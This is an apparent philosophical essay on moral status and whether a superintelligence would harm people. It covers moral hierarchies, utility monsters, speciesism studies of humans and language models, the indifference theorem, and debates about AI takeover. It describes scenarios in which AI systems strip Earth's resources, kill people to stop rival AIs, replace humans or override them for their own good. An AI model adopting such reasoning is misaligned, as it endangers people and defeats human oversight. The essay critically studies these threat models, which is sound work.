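Equal consideration can still lead to unequal treatment. A slap that makes a baby scream may hardly bother a horse, so slapping the baby is worse. Singer also thinks that killing a being with plans for its future usually does more harm than killing one without any. In his view, mental capacity matters because it affects how much harm an act does (h in the weighing rule), but each unit of harm should get the same weight (w) for every mind.

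Shelly Kagan thinks w should vary too. In *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, a lecture series he later made into a book, Kagan (2016) defended a hierarchy in which animals differ from people, and from one another, in how much their lives, pains and pleasures matter. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, explain that Kagan multiplies an interest by the moral status of whoever has it, and that this status depends on psychological attributes and potentials. Suppose a mouse has a fiftieth of a person's status. Fifty units of mouse pain are then only as bad as one unit of human pain, even though the mouse feels each unit just as sharply. But Kagan insists, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, that animals have moral standing, so the mouse still counts for something.

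One of Kagan's arguments against equal consideration is that it demands too much of us. Another starts from agency, which he considers the ultimate basis of moral standing. In *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, Brouwer and van der Deijl reject both premises. The demandingness argument looks weak on its own, because a morality can be very demanding and still be correct.

Another difficulty is that some people with severe cognitive impairments have less mental capacity than some animals. If status depends on mental capacity, these people rank below other people, which hardly anyone will accept. A defender of the hierarchy can avoid this by basing status on what is typical of someone's species. But then status no longer depends on anything about the individual, so it is harder to see why it should matter so much. This approach would also give all humans equal status but still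 rank us below superintelligent machines, if such machines typically have far greater capacities than we do.

### If a higher mind exists

Some philosophers hold that people have full moral status and that no being could have more. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-patient" for a being with higher moral status than people. They report that Kagan thinks one is possible, because the capacities that give people their status could exist to a superhuman degree. If a super-patient had fifty times our status, its mild headache could matter more than a person's migraine.

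Robert Nozick raised this possibility in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He was examining a position he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", which lets us sacrifice an animal whenever the benefit to others is larger than the loss, but forbids sacrificing a person for others' benefit. Nozick asked whether the ban protects people from everyone or only from their equals. He imagined visitors from another planet who go through all the stages of moral development that psychologists find in human children, and then fourteen more that they can't explain to us. They claim that it is permissible to sacrifice us for their well-being, and that they see this now although they didn't as children.

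We couldn't check the visitors' claim. A toddler can't check what adults tell it about morality either, and the adults are often right. But liars would make the same claim, and so would sincere visitors whose fourteen extra stages had made them worse. Nozick's story shows that a higher status is conceivable, but it gives us no reason to believe anyone who claims to have one.

Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, argue that Nozick's two-part position is not common sense, though many people assume it is. On their reading of the psychological evidence, people think there are limits on what we may do to animals for the greater good, but that these limits are much weaker than those protecting humans. If protection comes in degrees like this, a higher mind might regard our protection as weaker than its own, and it needn't cross a sharp line before it may harm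 us.

Philosophers have debated the same problem in connection with human enhancement. One worry is that people given vastly greater mental powers by drugs or genetic changes would outrank everyone else. Allen Buchanan replied in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), suggesting that the status of a person has a threshold. Anyone who can understand and respond to moral reasons has reached it, and being better at this doesn't make anyone more of a person. Similarly, a citizen who gets one vote at eighteen still has only one at sixty, however much wiser she has become. If moral status works this way, a superintelligence's status would be at most equal to ours.

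Thomas Douglas, in *Human Enhancement and Supra-Personal Moral Status* (2013), argued that Buchanan's reply fails. Anyone who thinks that the step from a mouse's mind to a person's raises moral status has to explain why another step of similar size would not. Jeff McMahan has also taken seriously the idea that sacrificing a being far above us might be harder to justify than sacrificing a person. The threshold is also suspiciously convenient for the people who propose it, because it lies just below them. Shulman and Bostrom are similarly suspicious of the idea that human-sized minds happen to be the most efficient at producing moral status.

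The threshold is more than a convenience, though. Any person who can consider moral reasons has an ability that a mouse lacks entirely, while a brilliant person only has more of the same ability. To outrank us, a higher mind would need some new capacity that mattered as much as this one. Nozick uses his fourteen stages to stand for such a capacity but doesn't describe it. Perhaps nobody could describe it to us, so the threshold view is reasonable but not certain.

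According to Shulman and Bostrom, Nicholas Agar argued in 2010 that people have a moral reason not to let anyone create "posthumans" who would surpass them in status, in power or in how well their lives could go, because the existence of such beings would leave the rest of us worse off. Douglas accepts that such beings might make it permissible to harm ordinary people in more situations, but replies that protection from harm, across everyone, need not be distributed worse than before.

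All of this concerns what a higher mind would be entitled to do. A paperclip maximizer could take our steel without a theory of moral status. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence will rank us low has to explain why it would adopt a ranking at all. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026) lists principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold. One, the gradualist principle, is that it would give less sentient species fewer rights and resources than its own. Van Belle assigns this "high" confidence but says that no empirical evidence supports the list.

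The gradualist principle combines two motives that could conflict, ranking minds by sentience and favouring one's own kind. If humans were more sentient than a machine, the first motive would lead it to rank them above itself, but the second would still lead it to favour machines. Van Belle gives equally high confidence to an opposing principle, that a superintelligence might treat lesser beings well because it hopes for the same treatment from its successors. Any mind that expects to be surpassed has some reason to dislike the rule that higher minds count for more.

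### Losing under equal consideration

People could also lose out to other minds without being ranked below them. Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings that gain far more from every sacrifice than the victims lose. A utilitarian who counts everyone equally seems to have to sacrifice everyone else to them. Shulman and Bostrom prefer the politer term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being.

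Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in many ways. Software is quick to copy, and computer hardware may become much cheaper to run than a human body. A mind on faster hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. It might also feel pleasures more intense than any of ours. They point out that a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having any more offspring, while no single meal helps it reproduce nearly as much, so evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, an asymmetry engineers wouldn't have to copy.

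They also offer figures that can serve as an example. Suppose the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of life against one. If each month is equally good for whoever lives it, equal consideration means the energy should go to the digital minds. In the weighing rule, B is 120, h is 1 and w is 1, so the person loses even though w hasn't fallen.

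Now suppose that a digital mind needs as much energy as a person, so the choice is between one month for it and one month for her. Under equal consideration, the two options are tied. But if the digital mind has three times her moral status, w drops to 1/3, so her month counts for only a third as much as the mind's and the energy should go to the mind.

A ranking can also save her. If each of the ten digital minds were very simple and had only 1/200 of her status, their 120 months would count for 0.6 of one of her months, and she would get the energy. People who worry about being outnumbered by simple minds might therefore want a ranking. But Buchanan's threshold wouldn't help her against ten minds that were her equals.

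*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate a single being whose interests outweigh a person's with many beings whose combined interests do. In the energy example, most of the digital minds' advantage comes from living efficiently, but a factor of ten comes from there being ten of them. Being outweighed by ten equals is familiar. An ambulance crew that can reach only one of two crashes goes to the one with more victims, and this doesn't make the other victims' interests trivial. It would be much stranger for a single being to outweigh us because it enjoys everything more than we do.

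The winner doesn't have to be intelligent in either case. Shulman and Bostrom's examples of easily satisfied preferences include wanting someone to press a red button at least once, and a mind with little intelligence could want that. A superintelligence, on the other hand, might have no feelings, and if well-being consists of good feelings, it would gain nothing from our resources. The argument gives reason to expect trouble for people only if super-beneficiaries exist and a powerful agent sets out to maximize total welfare.

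Such an agent could do a great deal of harm. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) supposes that the resources that make a hundred people happy could instead make a million super-beneficiaries ten times happier, producing 100,000 times as much happiness. A system trained to maximize well-being might then replace the people. An engineer might try to prevent this by training the system to believe that humans are more valuable than any number of super-beneficiaries. Barrington warns that a capable system would look for what makes this true. It might decide that human DNA is what makes us valuable, and replace us with unfeeling creatures that have it. He would rather give the system an absolute prohibition that it obeys even when it believes a violation would produce more value. No gain B is big enough to override such a prohibition, so it isn't equivalent to a large w. It protects people only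 if its wording covers every act its designers wanted to rule out.

Super-beneficiaries pose less of a problem for people who aren't utilitarians, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that they still pose one. If a government paid an equal basic income to everyone, including digital minds that could copy themselves within minutes, the payment would fall until it could support a digital mind but not a human being. If digital minds also had equal votes, they would soon control the government.

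Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. For someone who wants to maximize total welfare, this is about 99.99% as good as leaving humans nothing. It could also be excellent for humans if digital minds make the world rich enough. If total wealth grew 100,000-fold, humanity's share would be ten times today's total wealth. A strict maximizer would still prefer to take the last 0.01%, so the compromise needs another justification, such as moral uncertainty or bargaining.

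### How people rank humans and animals

People who predict that a superintelligence will see us as ants often assume that humans care less about animals because animals are less intelligent. Psychologists have tested this assumption by describing to participants animals that are at least as intelligent as humans.

In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 Americans to choose between two patients with a fatal disease when there was medicine for only one. The patients were cognitively impaired humans and chimpanzees with either "lower" or "higher" mental capacity. The researchers told participants that all the patients could suffer equally. When the human had higher capacity and the chimpanzee lower, 86% of participants favoured the human. When the capacities were reversed, 66% still favoured the human, 14% favoured the chimpanzee, and the rest thought it equally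 right to save either.

Even the "higher" capacity in this experiment was below a typical adult's, consisting of some language, basic planning and a basic sense of right and wrong. A second experiment, with 253 people, included chimpanzees with mental powers above the human level. In the three dilemmas where the chimpanzee was the more capable patient, an average of 53% of choices favoured the human and 29% the chimpanzee.

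Capacity affected these people's choices, but species affected them more, and it mattered which species. In a third experiment, 85% of choices favoured humans over monkeys, while only 55% favoured humans over members of an extraterrestrial species that was typically as intelligent as ours. When the extraterrestrial species was typically no more intelligent than monkeys, the figure was 60%, which was not significantly different from 55%. People apparently ranked monkeys below aliens for some reason other than intelligence.

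In later experiments, Caviola and colleagues asked whom a non-human rescuer should save. Many participants thought that every individual, human or not, should put its own species first. An AI system that had learned this rule from us, and thought of machines as its own kind, would favour machines over people however small the capability gap was, so people would gain little by becoming more intelligent.

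Children give less weight to species than adults do. Wilks and colleagues (2021) found that most children aged five to nine would save ten dogs rather than one human, whereas most adults would save one human rather than a hundred dogs. The children and adults had similar beliefs about how intelligent and sentient dogs and people are. In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) investigated the difference using a story in which magical snow had made some monkeys and people very clever and others much less so. In one dilemma, participants chose between a really smart person and a monkey smarter than any person could be. On a scale from −1 (save the person) to 1 (save the monkey), American children averaged 0.41 and Spanish children 0.45. Adults leaned slightly towards the person, averaging −0.20 in the American sample and −0.09 in the Spanish one.

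Caring less about species seems to explain most of what these children did; they weren't simply siding with the cleverer mind. The American children showed no significant preference for a smart person over a less smart one, or for a smart monkey over a less smart one. They were also about evenly split between a smart person and a less smart monkey.

Adults' preference for humans over animals seems to survive reflection. *Liking but devaluing animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) found that people who were thinking emotionally distinguished between animals according to how likeable they were. When people deliberated, they gave dogs roughly the same moral status as pigs, but they gave humans a higher status than animals and were no more generous to dogs or pigs.

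People also apply the intelligence standard selectively. Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan, in *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less* (2016), told participants about the intelligence of pigs, tapirs and an invented animal. Learning that the animal was intelligent raised participants' moral concern for the tapir and the invented animal, but not for the pig, the only one of the three they were likely to eat. Other studies that Caviola and colleagues review found that people tend to underrate the capacity of food animals to suffer, which makes h too low as well. A ranking of minds may therefore be partly an excuse, since the stronger party can ignore intelligence when it is inconvenient.

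### How language models rank them

Language models learn from what people write, so they might be expected to copy these habits. In one test from *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues showed 17 models 1,003 everyday remarks that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average the models classified 86% of the remarks as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% morally wrong. More capable models were not consistently more or less likely to condemn the remarks. An earlier survey by Takeshita and Rzepka, *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024), found that OpenAI's GPT models did not reject speciesist practices by default. Adding an anti-speciesist instruction to the prompt partly changed this, most clearly in GPT-4, so the default answers don't seem to reflect a deeply fixed ranking of species.

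Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models the dilemmas about impaired humans and chimpanzees, asking each question 50 times. In the table below, 1 means definitely saving the first patient, 7 means definitely saving the second, and 4 means both choices are equally right.

| First patient and second patient | People's average | Models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable human, more capable chimpanzee | 2.65 | 5.86 to 7.00 in five models, 4.00 in two |
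| Less capable human, less capable chimpanzee | 2.08 | 4.00 in all seven |
| More capable human, more capable chimpanzee | 2.05 | 4.00 in all seven |
| More capable human, less capable chimpanzee | 1.72 | 1.00 to 1.72 in six models, 4.00 in one |
| More capable human, less capable human | 3.24 | 1.00 to 2.36 in six models, 4.00 in one |

When the chimpanzee was more capable than the human, five of the seven models chose to save the chimpanzee, and the other two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, were neutral. People given the same choice usually chose to save the human. Most of the models also strongly preferred saving a more capable human over a less capable one, while two-thirds of the people thought it equally right to save either.

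A model that applied this pattern to a choice between a person and a more capable AI would save the AI. This possibility is a good reason to test such choices directly, but the result is weak evidence about what a model would do. The more capable chimpanzee was still less capable than a typical adult, so no model had to choose between an ordinary human and a superior mind. The models also had no stake in the outcome, since they were choosing between two strangers.

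The answers also don't show how much less the models valued the human. Someone who thinks one patient matters 1% more than another can still be sure which one to save. And the models were choosing which patient to rescue, whereas the builders at the anthill do the harm themselves.

The wording may have produced much of the effect. The instructions drew attention to mental capacity and stressed that some patients had exactly the same amount of it. All seven models answered exactly 4.00 every time a human and a chimpanzee were equally capable. This looks more like following a cue in the question than weighing two lives. Jotautaitė and colleagues say they don't know whether the models would have favoured a plainly irrelevant feature if the question had emphasized that instead. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their training data may have included the original psychological questionnaires.

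In another test, the same models had to choose between boats carrying humans and boats carrying dogs or pigs, with no mention of mental capacity. They nearly always chose to save one human, even over a hundred animals. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models assume humans have greater mental capacity and give capacity a lot of weight. If so, a model might also save one superior mind over a hundred people. But the models may instead have learned to put humans first, which would also explain these choices. They would then set that rule aside only when told that a chimpanzee is the equal of a human. Such a rule would protect people from a more capable AI for as long as the model followed it.

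## When larger plans make harm look like an acceptable cost

An agent could rank people as highly as itself and still harm them if it stood to gain enough. In the weighing rule, w stays the same while B, the gain from the harmful plan, grows.

Suppose a planner counts the loss of a family's home as a cost of $500,000, whatever the project. She rejects a farmer's plan for a pond that would flood one house and earn him $20,000 more than any alternative that floods nobody. She then approves a city reservoir that would flood 200 houses, because it would be worth $2 billion more than the best harmless alternative and she counts the harm as $100 million. She cares about each family as much as before, but the reservoir's gain is so large that the loss of 200 homes cancels only 5% of it.

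Larger plans threaten bystanders when the gain grows faster than the harm, not simply because they are larger. If the city instead dug 100,000 ponds, each flooding one house for a gain of $20,000, the total gain would still be $2 billion, but the harm would be $50 billion and she would refuse.

Another easy mistake is to compare the harm with a plan's total value instead of what the plan gains over a harmless alternative. Suppose the reservoir is worth $2 billion, but a desalination plant that floods nobody would be worth $1.95 billion. B is then only $50 million, which is less than the $100 million of harm, so the families keep their homes. A superintelligence's plans might be worth an astronomical amount, but what matters to people is how much of that it would lose by working around them.

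### How capability changes the sparing cost

A more capable agent knows of more plans, and this can protect the weaker party. For example, an engineer who knows about desalination can supply water without flooding a village's valley for a reservoir. But a better engineer may also discover lithium under the village, which creates a new reason to displace it. Greater intelligence can improve both the best harmful plan and the best harmless one. The agent gives up less by sparing the weaker party only if the harmless plan improves more, and logic alone doesn't determine whether it will.

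An agent's goal affects whether harming others is useful to it. If the goal is to vaccinate everyone in a city, a capable agent may be able to finish without hurting anyone, in which case harm would gain it nothing. If the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, the agent always has a use for the steel in someone's house. Even the vaccination goal can become open-ended if the agent wants to be as certain as possible that it has finished, because it can always check again or build another backup clinic.

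Whether an agent's concern for humans grows with its resources also matters. Suppose humans need 10 units of resources to survive, and an agent could use those units for itself. One agent would give up at most 5 units to spare the humans, however much it owns, while another would give up as much as one millionth of whatever it owns.

| Agent's holdings | Most the first agent would pay | Most the second agent would pay | Who spares the humans? |
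|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 units | 5 | 0.001 | Neither |
| 10 million units | 5 | 10 | The second is exactly undecided |
| 1 trillion units | 5 | 1 million | The second |

The first agent never spares the humans, however rich it becomes. If it owns N units and takes everything, it ends up with N. If it spares the humans, it ends up with N − 10 units plus something it values at 5, which is worse by 5 for any N.

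The second agent behaves differently because each extra unit matters less to it as its resources grow. For example, it might care equally about every doubling of its resources, so that its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of N. Giving up 10 units then lowers its satisfaction by about 10/N, which shrinks as N grows. If the humans' survival adds one millionth to its satisfaction, it spares them once N exceeds about 10 million.

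The two agents could be equally intelligent. A third agent that valued sparing the humans at a fixed 15 units would spare them whether it had a thousand units or a trillion. So knowing only that an agent has "some concern" for people, or that it is very rich, isn't enough to predict what it will do.

The order of events also matters. An agent of the second kind that starts with a thousand units may take the humans' 10 units, leaving no humans to spare by the time it owns a trillion. If it looks ahead, it may compare the 10 units with everything it expects to own eventually, and spare the humans from the start. But giving up 10 units early also slows its growth, and that delay could reduce its final wealth by more than 10 units or by less.

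### The indifference theorem

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to study what an agent does to a place it doesn't care about at all. Convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or staying in operation, help an agent achieve almost any final goal.

In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, and at each step the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use up resources, such as energy or machinery, and some produce them. The agent can use what it gets from one region in another. It scores the final state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total score. The agent is indifferent to one region, called Earth here, which means it gives every possible state of that region the same score.

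Suppose the agent can extract resources from Earth and recover whatever it uses to do so, as solar panels eventually return the energy used to make them. Suppose also that the extraction uses nothing the agent needs for its plans elsewhere, and that Earth's resources would let it carry out a plan elsewhere that scores higher than anything it could do without them. Then every optimal plan takes resources from Earth.

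Let u be the best score the agent can get outside Earth without using Earth's resources. Any plan that leaves those resources alone scores at most u outside Earth, while the plan that uses them scores more than u. The agent is indifferent to Earth, so Earth's own score is the same in both cases. A plan that leaves Earth's resources alone is therefore never the best one.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares then extend the theorem to an agent that has some concern for Earth. Let Δu be the difference between the agent's scores for the best and worst possible states of Earth. If Earth's resources would raise the agent's score elsewhere by more than Δu, every optimal plan still takes some of them. For example, if Δu is 5 points and the resources would add 6 points elsewhere, the agent takes some of them. In the weighing rule, Δu is an upper limit on w × h, the weighted harm.

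But taking resources needn't hurt anyone. The agent could satisfy the theorem by putting one solar panel in an empty desert. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a stronger result from a toy example called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1, and it wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to a region and there are enough 0s elsewhere to change, it burns every digit in that region, except perhaps one. If it cares about the region, it leaves at most one 0 there and burns the other 0s or changes them into 1s. Inhabitants who liked having an even mixture of 0s and 1s lose it in both cases.

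An indifferent superintelligence could take resources from both Earth and the asteroids. This answers the claim that it would leave Earth alone because there is far more energy elsewhere. It would leave Earth alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find such a loss implausible, because a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and its living matter holds roughly another 100 million.

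The model assumes that the agent foresees the results of all its actions and always finds the best plan, which no real system can do. It also assumes that regions affect one another only through the resources the agent moves between them. The agent scores only the final state of the universe, so the model cannot represent an agent that objects to stealing in itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that unlimited foresight and independent regions are unrealistic. They also say that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds the informal argument obvious.

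In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that theorems of this kind provide little support for predictions of catastrophe. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A prediction that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity therefore needs to assume both that power is useful to them and that they would want it enough to accept that result.

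Thorstad adds that these theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, and that many of them consider only agents with little moral understanding or motivation. Existing systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so the claim that a superintelligence would lack moral understanding needs an argument. The claim that it would lack moral motivation needs one too. He considers Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result a claim about trade-offs between values that adds little to familiar discussions of such trade-offs.

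These are good objections to using the theorem as a forecast, but they don't refute it, because it only describes what an indifferent agent would do if the other conditions held. The extension also shows that an agent needn't be amoral to do harm, since an agent with limited concern for others can still harm them for a large enough gain. Thorstad writes that he might bend his scruples occasionally but wouldn't abandon them even for a great gain. In the model he would have a very large Δu, or he might follow a rule that the model can't represent. We can't infer from the theorem whether an AI system would be like him. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise concludes that there is "an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim may be of limited use for prediction.

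### Would slight kindness be enough?

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restated the argument about indifference without the mathematics in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that an AI that cared nothing for people would use the biosphere for energy, or let it freeze by enclosing the Sun. It might also kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. Soares thought making an AI care even a tiny bit about people would be almost as hard as giving it exactly the right goals.

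The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares should quantify the argument. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Keeping Earth habitable while building its industries might delay the AI by about a month. Preventing people from causing serious trouble would take much less than a trillionth of the resources of even a moderately advanced civilization. He argued that the gain from killing everyone would be so small that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more.

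A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano thinks most human societies would spend much more than that on things like helping aliens or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He also thinks minds acquire their preferences by messy processes, so an AI could easily end up caring slightly about the civilization that created it. He knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that it wouldn't.

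Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, mostly because of situations in which sparing people would require a large sacrifice or the AI would have some other reason to harm them. If AI systems were fighting one another, a lead of a few days could give one of them a much larger share of everything, so a system that protected the human habitat might lose the war. A weak system might be unable to protect itself from people without killing them. Another might want to turn Earth in particular into a data centre, or might dislike people.

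An AI might also be impatient. If it valued each year 10% less than the year before, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it hoped to achieve by nearly 1%. That loss is billions of times larger than the trillionth in Christiano's estimate, and slight kindness wouldn't be enough to make the AI accept it.

Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that didn't care at all. He thought an AI was moderately likely to care a little about something like humans, but he wouldn't call it survival if the AI replaced people with an optimized imitation. Humans trying to preserve nature might also change it deeply, for example to end the suffering of wild animals. In the Bit Universe, too, an agent that cares about a region rearranges it to suit its own taste. A trillionth of a superintelligence's resources could support everyone alive, but they could equally support creatures that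 the system likes better and still thinks of as human. Slight kindness would save people only if the AI directed it at the actual people and at what they want.

Another participant suggested that an AI with values loosely based on human culture might respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, even if it had no wish to create humans where there were none. This would prevent the replacement that Soares had in mind, because an imitation wouldn't be one of the beings whose boundaries the AI respected. Nobody in the exchange had evidence that training would produce such values, and opinions about the outcome shifted. One commenter first gave a 50% chance that a takeover by a misaligned AI would kill more than 99% of people, and later lowered it to about 20%.

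#### A little sunlight

In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky criticizes the optimistic argument that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth because the solar system is so large. He imagines a superintelligence building a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun that captures nearly all its light. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, so leaving a hole to let that light through would reduce the energy collected by about that fraction.

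The businessman Bernard Arnault had a fortune of $170 billion, and the same fraction of it is $77.18. Yudkowsky says Arnault won't give you $77 merely because he has $170 billion. He could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but he would do so because he wanted the cookie, not because he was rich.

Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence that wanted to keep people alive would need little of the solar system's energy to do so. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everyone, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth alone. Growing food with sunlight would take much more, because plants waste most of the light, but there would still be plenty to spare.

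Yudkowsky is right that an AI with no concern for people (w = 0) would take the sunlight for even the smallest gain B, and Christiano is right that if B is tiny, a w only slightly above zero would prevent it. They disagree about how likely an AI is to have that slight concern. Yudkowsky observes that if Arnault gave $77 each to random causes until his money ran out, he would support fewer than three billion of them, so any particular cause would almost certainly get nothing. Christiano's position is stronger here. Yudkowsky's argument would be strong if an AI's concerns were selected at random from everything it could care about, but people built the AI and dealt with it throughout its development, so they aren't a random cause to it.

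The outcome also depends on which total the agent measures the fraction against. An agent willing to give up a billionth of its energy would leave the hole, since the hole takes less than half of that. An agent willing to give up only a trillionth wouldn't leave the hole if it had just one star. It would need the light of about 450 stars before Earth's share fell to a trillionth, and Earth would have frozen long before then unless the agent had planned ahead. Christiano's figure of a trillionth makes sense if the AI compares Earth with everything it will ever reach, but it is too small if the AI considers only the solar system.

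Yudkowsky's simplest explanation for why a superintelligence would want all of the Sun's light is commercial. If a company built an AI that used only a small solar panel, it would consider the project a failure and build another. An AI designed to minimize its own effort might also build a more ambitious one to do its work. And if training gives an AI a hundred different goals, more energy would probably always help with at least one of them.

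The last of these answers, like Christiano's argument, relies on an AI's goals being messy. If an AI has a hundred goals that nobody planned, one may well be open-ended, but another may well concern the people around it. Such an AI might enclose the Sun but leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

### Rules against harmful means

Absolute prohibitions, such as the one Barrington would give AI systems, stop large plans from outweighing people's interests. Ordinary human morality contains many such prohibitions. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, argued that humans need these rules because they deceive themselves.

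Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that evolution gave people a tendency to believe they are seizing power for the good of the tribe, and then to use that power for themselves. He compares this to running on corrupted hardware. If someone concludes that everyone would benefit if they took over, that conclusion is poor evidence that everyone would. People overestimate the benefits of a plan when they stand to gain from it, so they do better to follow a rule against seizing power than to trust their own weighing of benefits and harms.

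Yudkowsky doesn't think these rules are right in themselves. He would not recommend them to a society of AIs whose estimates were well calibrated, so that, for example, things they were 90% sure of were true 90% of the time. Philosophers often ask whether it is right to push an innocent person in front of a train if this is the only way to save five others. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to usually find a better third option. But if a well-designed AI really had only those two options and judged it wiser to push, he wouldn't find that alarming. Some readers noted that the philosopher R. M. Hare had drawn a similar contrast between ordinary people, who need rules, and an imaginary archangel, who doesn't.

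If Yudkowsky is right, a more reliable mind could do things that a decent person refuses to do, without caring any less about the victims. Many people would reject this conclusion because they think killing an innocent person wrongs the victim even when the killer's estimates are perfect. Other objections accept Yudkowsky's view that rules are justified by their results.

One reader, Phil Goetz, objected that human bias is only part of the reason for such rules, because the consequences of an action are also hard to predict. Yudkowsky could reply that a calibrated mind already allows for its uncertainty, but errors can accumulate in a search even when no estimate is biased in the agent's favour. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 harmful plans, none of which is worth the harm, and judges each correctly 99% of the time. It will mistakenly judge about ten worthwhile. If it carries out the best-looking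 one, it does serious harm without any self-deception. A more capable agent may make fewer errors per plan, but it also considers more plans.

A calibrated mind would correct for this too, but it is hard to establish that a mind is calibrated about the plans that matter most. Weather forecasters can check thousands of forecasts against the weather, but nobody has thousands of attempts at reorganizing a planet to check. An AI could therefore be extremely reliable at everything anyone has tested and still be confidently wrong about a plan on that scale.

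Another reader asked about cases where the stakes are enormous, such as killing one person to save an astronomical number. Someone replied that higher stakes make it even more important not to rely on a feeling that the plan will work. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a plan would make the world 100,000 times better if it succeeded and destroy everything if it failed. An agent that only compares expected gains and losses goes ahead if it thinks the chance of success is greater than 1 in 100,000. If the true chance is one in ten million but the agent estimates one in ten thousand, it goes ahead, even though it correctly believes that the plan will almost certainly fail and destroy everything.

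Yudkowsky also claimed that power wouldn't corrupt a well-designed AI, because corruption by power is a specific product of human evolution. A reader answered that corrupted humans would write the program. Another thought that programmers wouldn't add such a bias on purpose but might add something like it by accident. This seems more likely now than it did in 2008, since language models learn from human writing, which contains many excuses for seizing power. Goetz added that competition might reward AIs for self-serving behaviour even if they inherited none of our biases.

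One commenter asked what an AI should do if it had good reason to think its own hardware was hostile. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, it should adopt rules, as humans do. A highly intelligent system might be good at finding its own flaws, but it would have to use its possibly flawed judgement to look for them. Yudkowsky says that people's distorted perceptions seem to them like the way things are, and a machine with a similar distortion might not notice it either.

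The people such a plan would harm are in an even worse position, because they can't tell an AI that is right from one that is confidently wrong. They have a reason to want it to follow a rule even if it is reliable. A capable agent may also lose very little by following the rule. As another reader remarked, killing people to stop them from doing harm is necessary only if one lacks the resources to stop them more gently. If Christiano's estimate is roughly right, an AI at peace would give up at most about a billionth of its resources by refusing to wipe out humanity, and if it had misjudged its own plans, the refusal would save everyone.

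## Overriding the weaker for its own good: the vaccinated child

A parent who holds a screaming child still for a measles vaccination does it for the child's own good, unlike the builders, utilitarians and paperclip maximizers of the earlier sections, who harm weaker agents to achieve something else. People who apply this example to AI reason roughly as follows.

1. The child objects to the needle because the child sees only the pain.
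2. The parent sees that the pain is a small harm that prevents a larger one, measles.
3. So what the child calls a problem is a step towards the child's own good, and the parent is right to go ahead.
4. A superintelligence would understand our situation far better than we do, as the parent understands the child's.
5. So some of what we would call problems would be steps towards our own good, and the superintelligence would be right to go ahead.

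Few people would dispute the first three steps. The conclusion includes the modest claim that we could be wrong to object to something a superintelligence does, which is surely true, since people are often wrong about what is good for them. But it also includes the much bolder claim that knowing better entitles the superintelligence to go ahead anyway. Between adults, knowing better isn't usually enough. A cardiologist knows far more than her patient about his heart, but in many countries he can refuse an operation even if he will die without it.

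The argument also doesn't help us tell a good superintelligence from a bad one. Suppose a poisoner approaches the child with a syringe and gives the same explanation as the parent. The child feels the same pain, and the gap in knowledge between child and adult is just as wide. Anyone could describe any harm as a step towards some good that the victim can't see, so the possibility of a hidden benefit isn't evidence that a particular harm has one.

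### A parent who cares

Unlike the poisoner, the parent gives the child's interests full weight. In the earlier arithmetic, a parent who cared much less about the child stayed at home. Caring parents also think the child's pain matters, though they think measles is worse. They hold the child's hand, ask for numbing cream and promise ice cream afterwards, which they wouldn't bother to do if they thought the pain was trivial.

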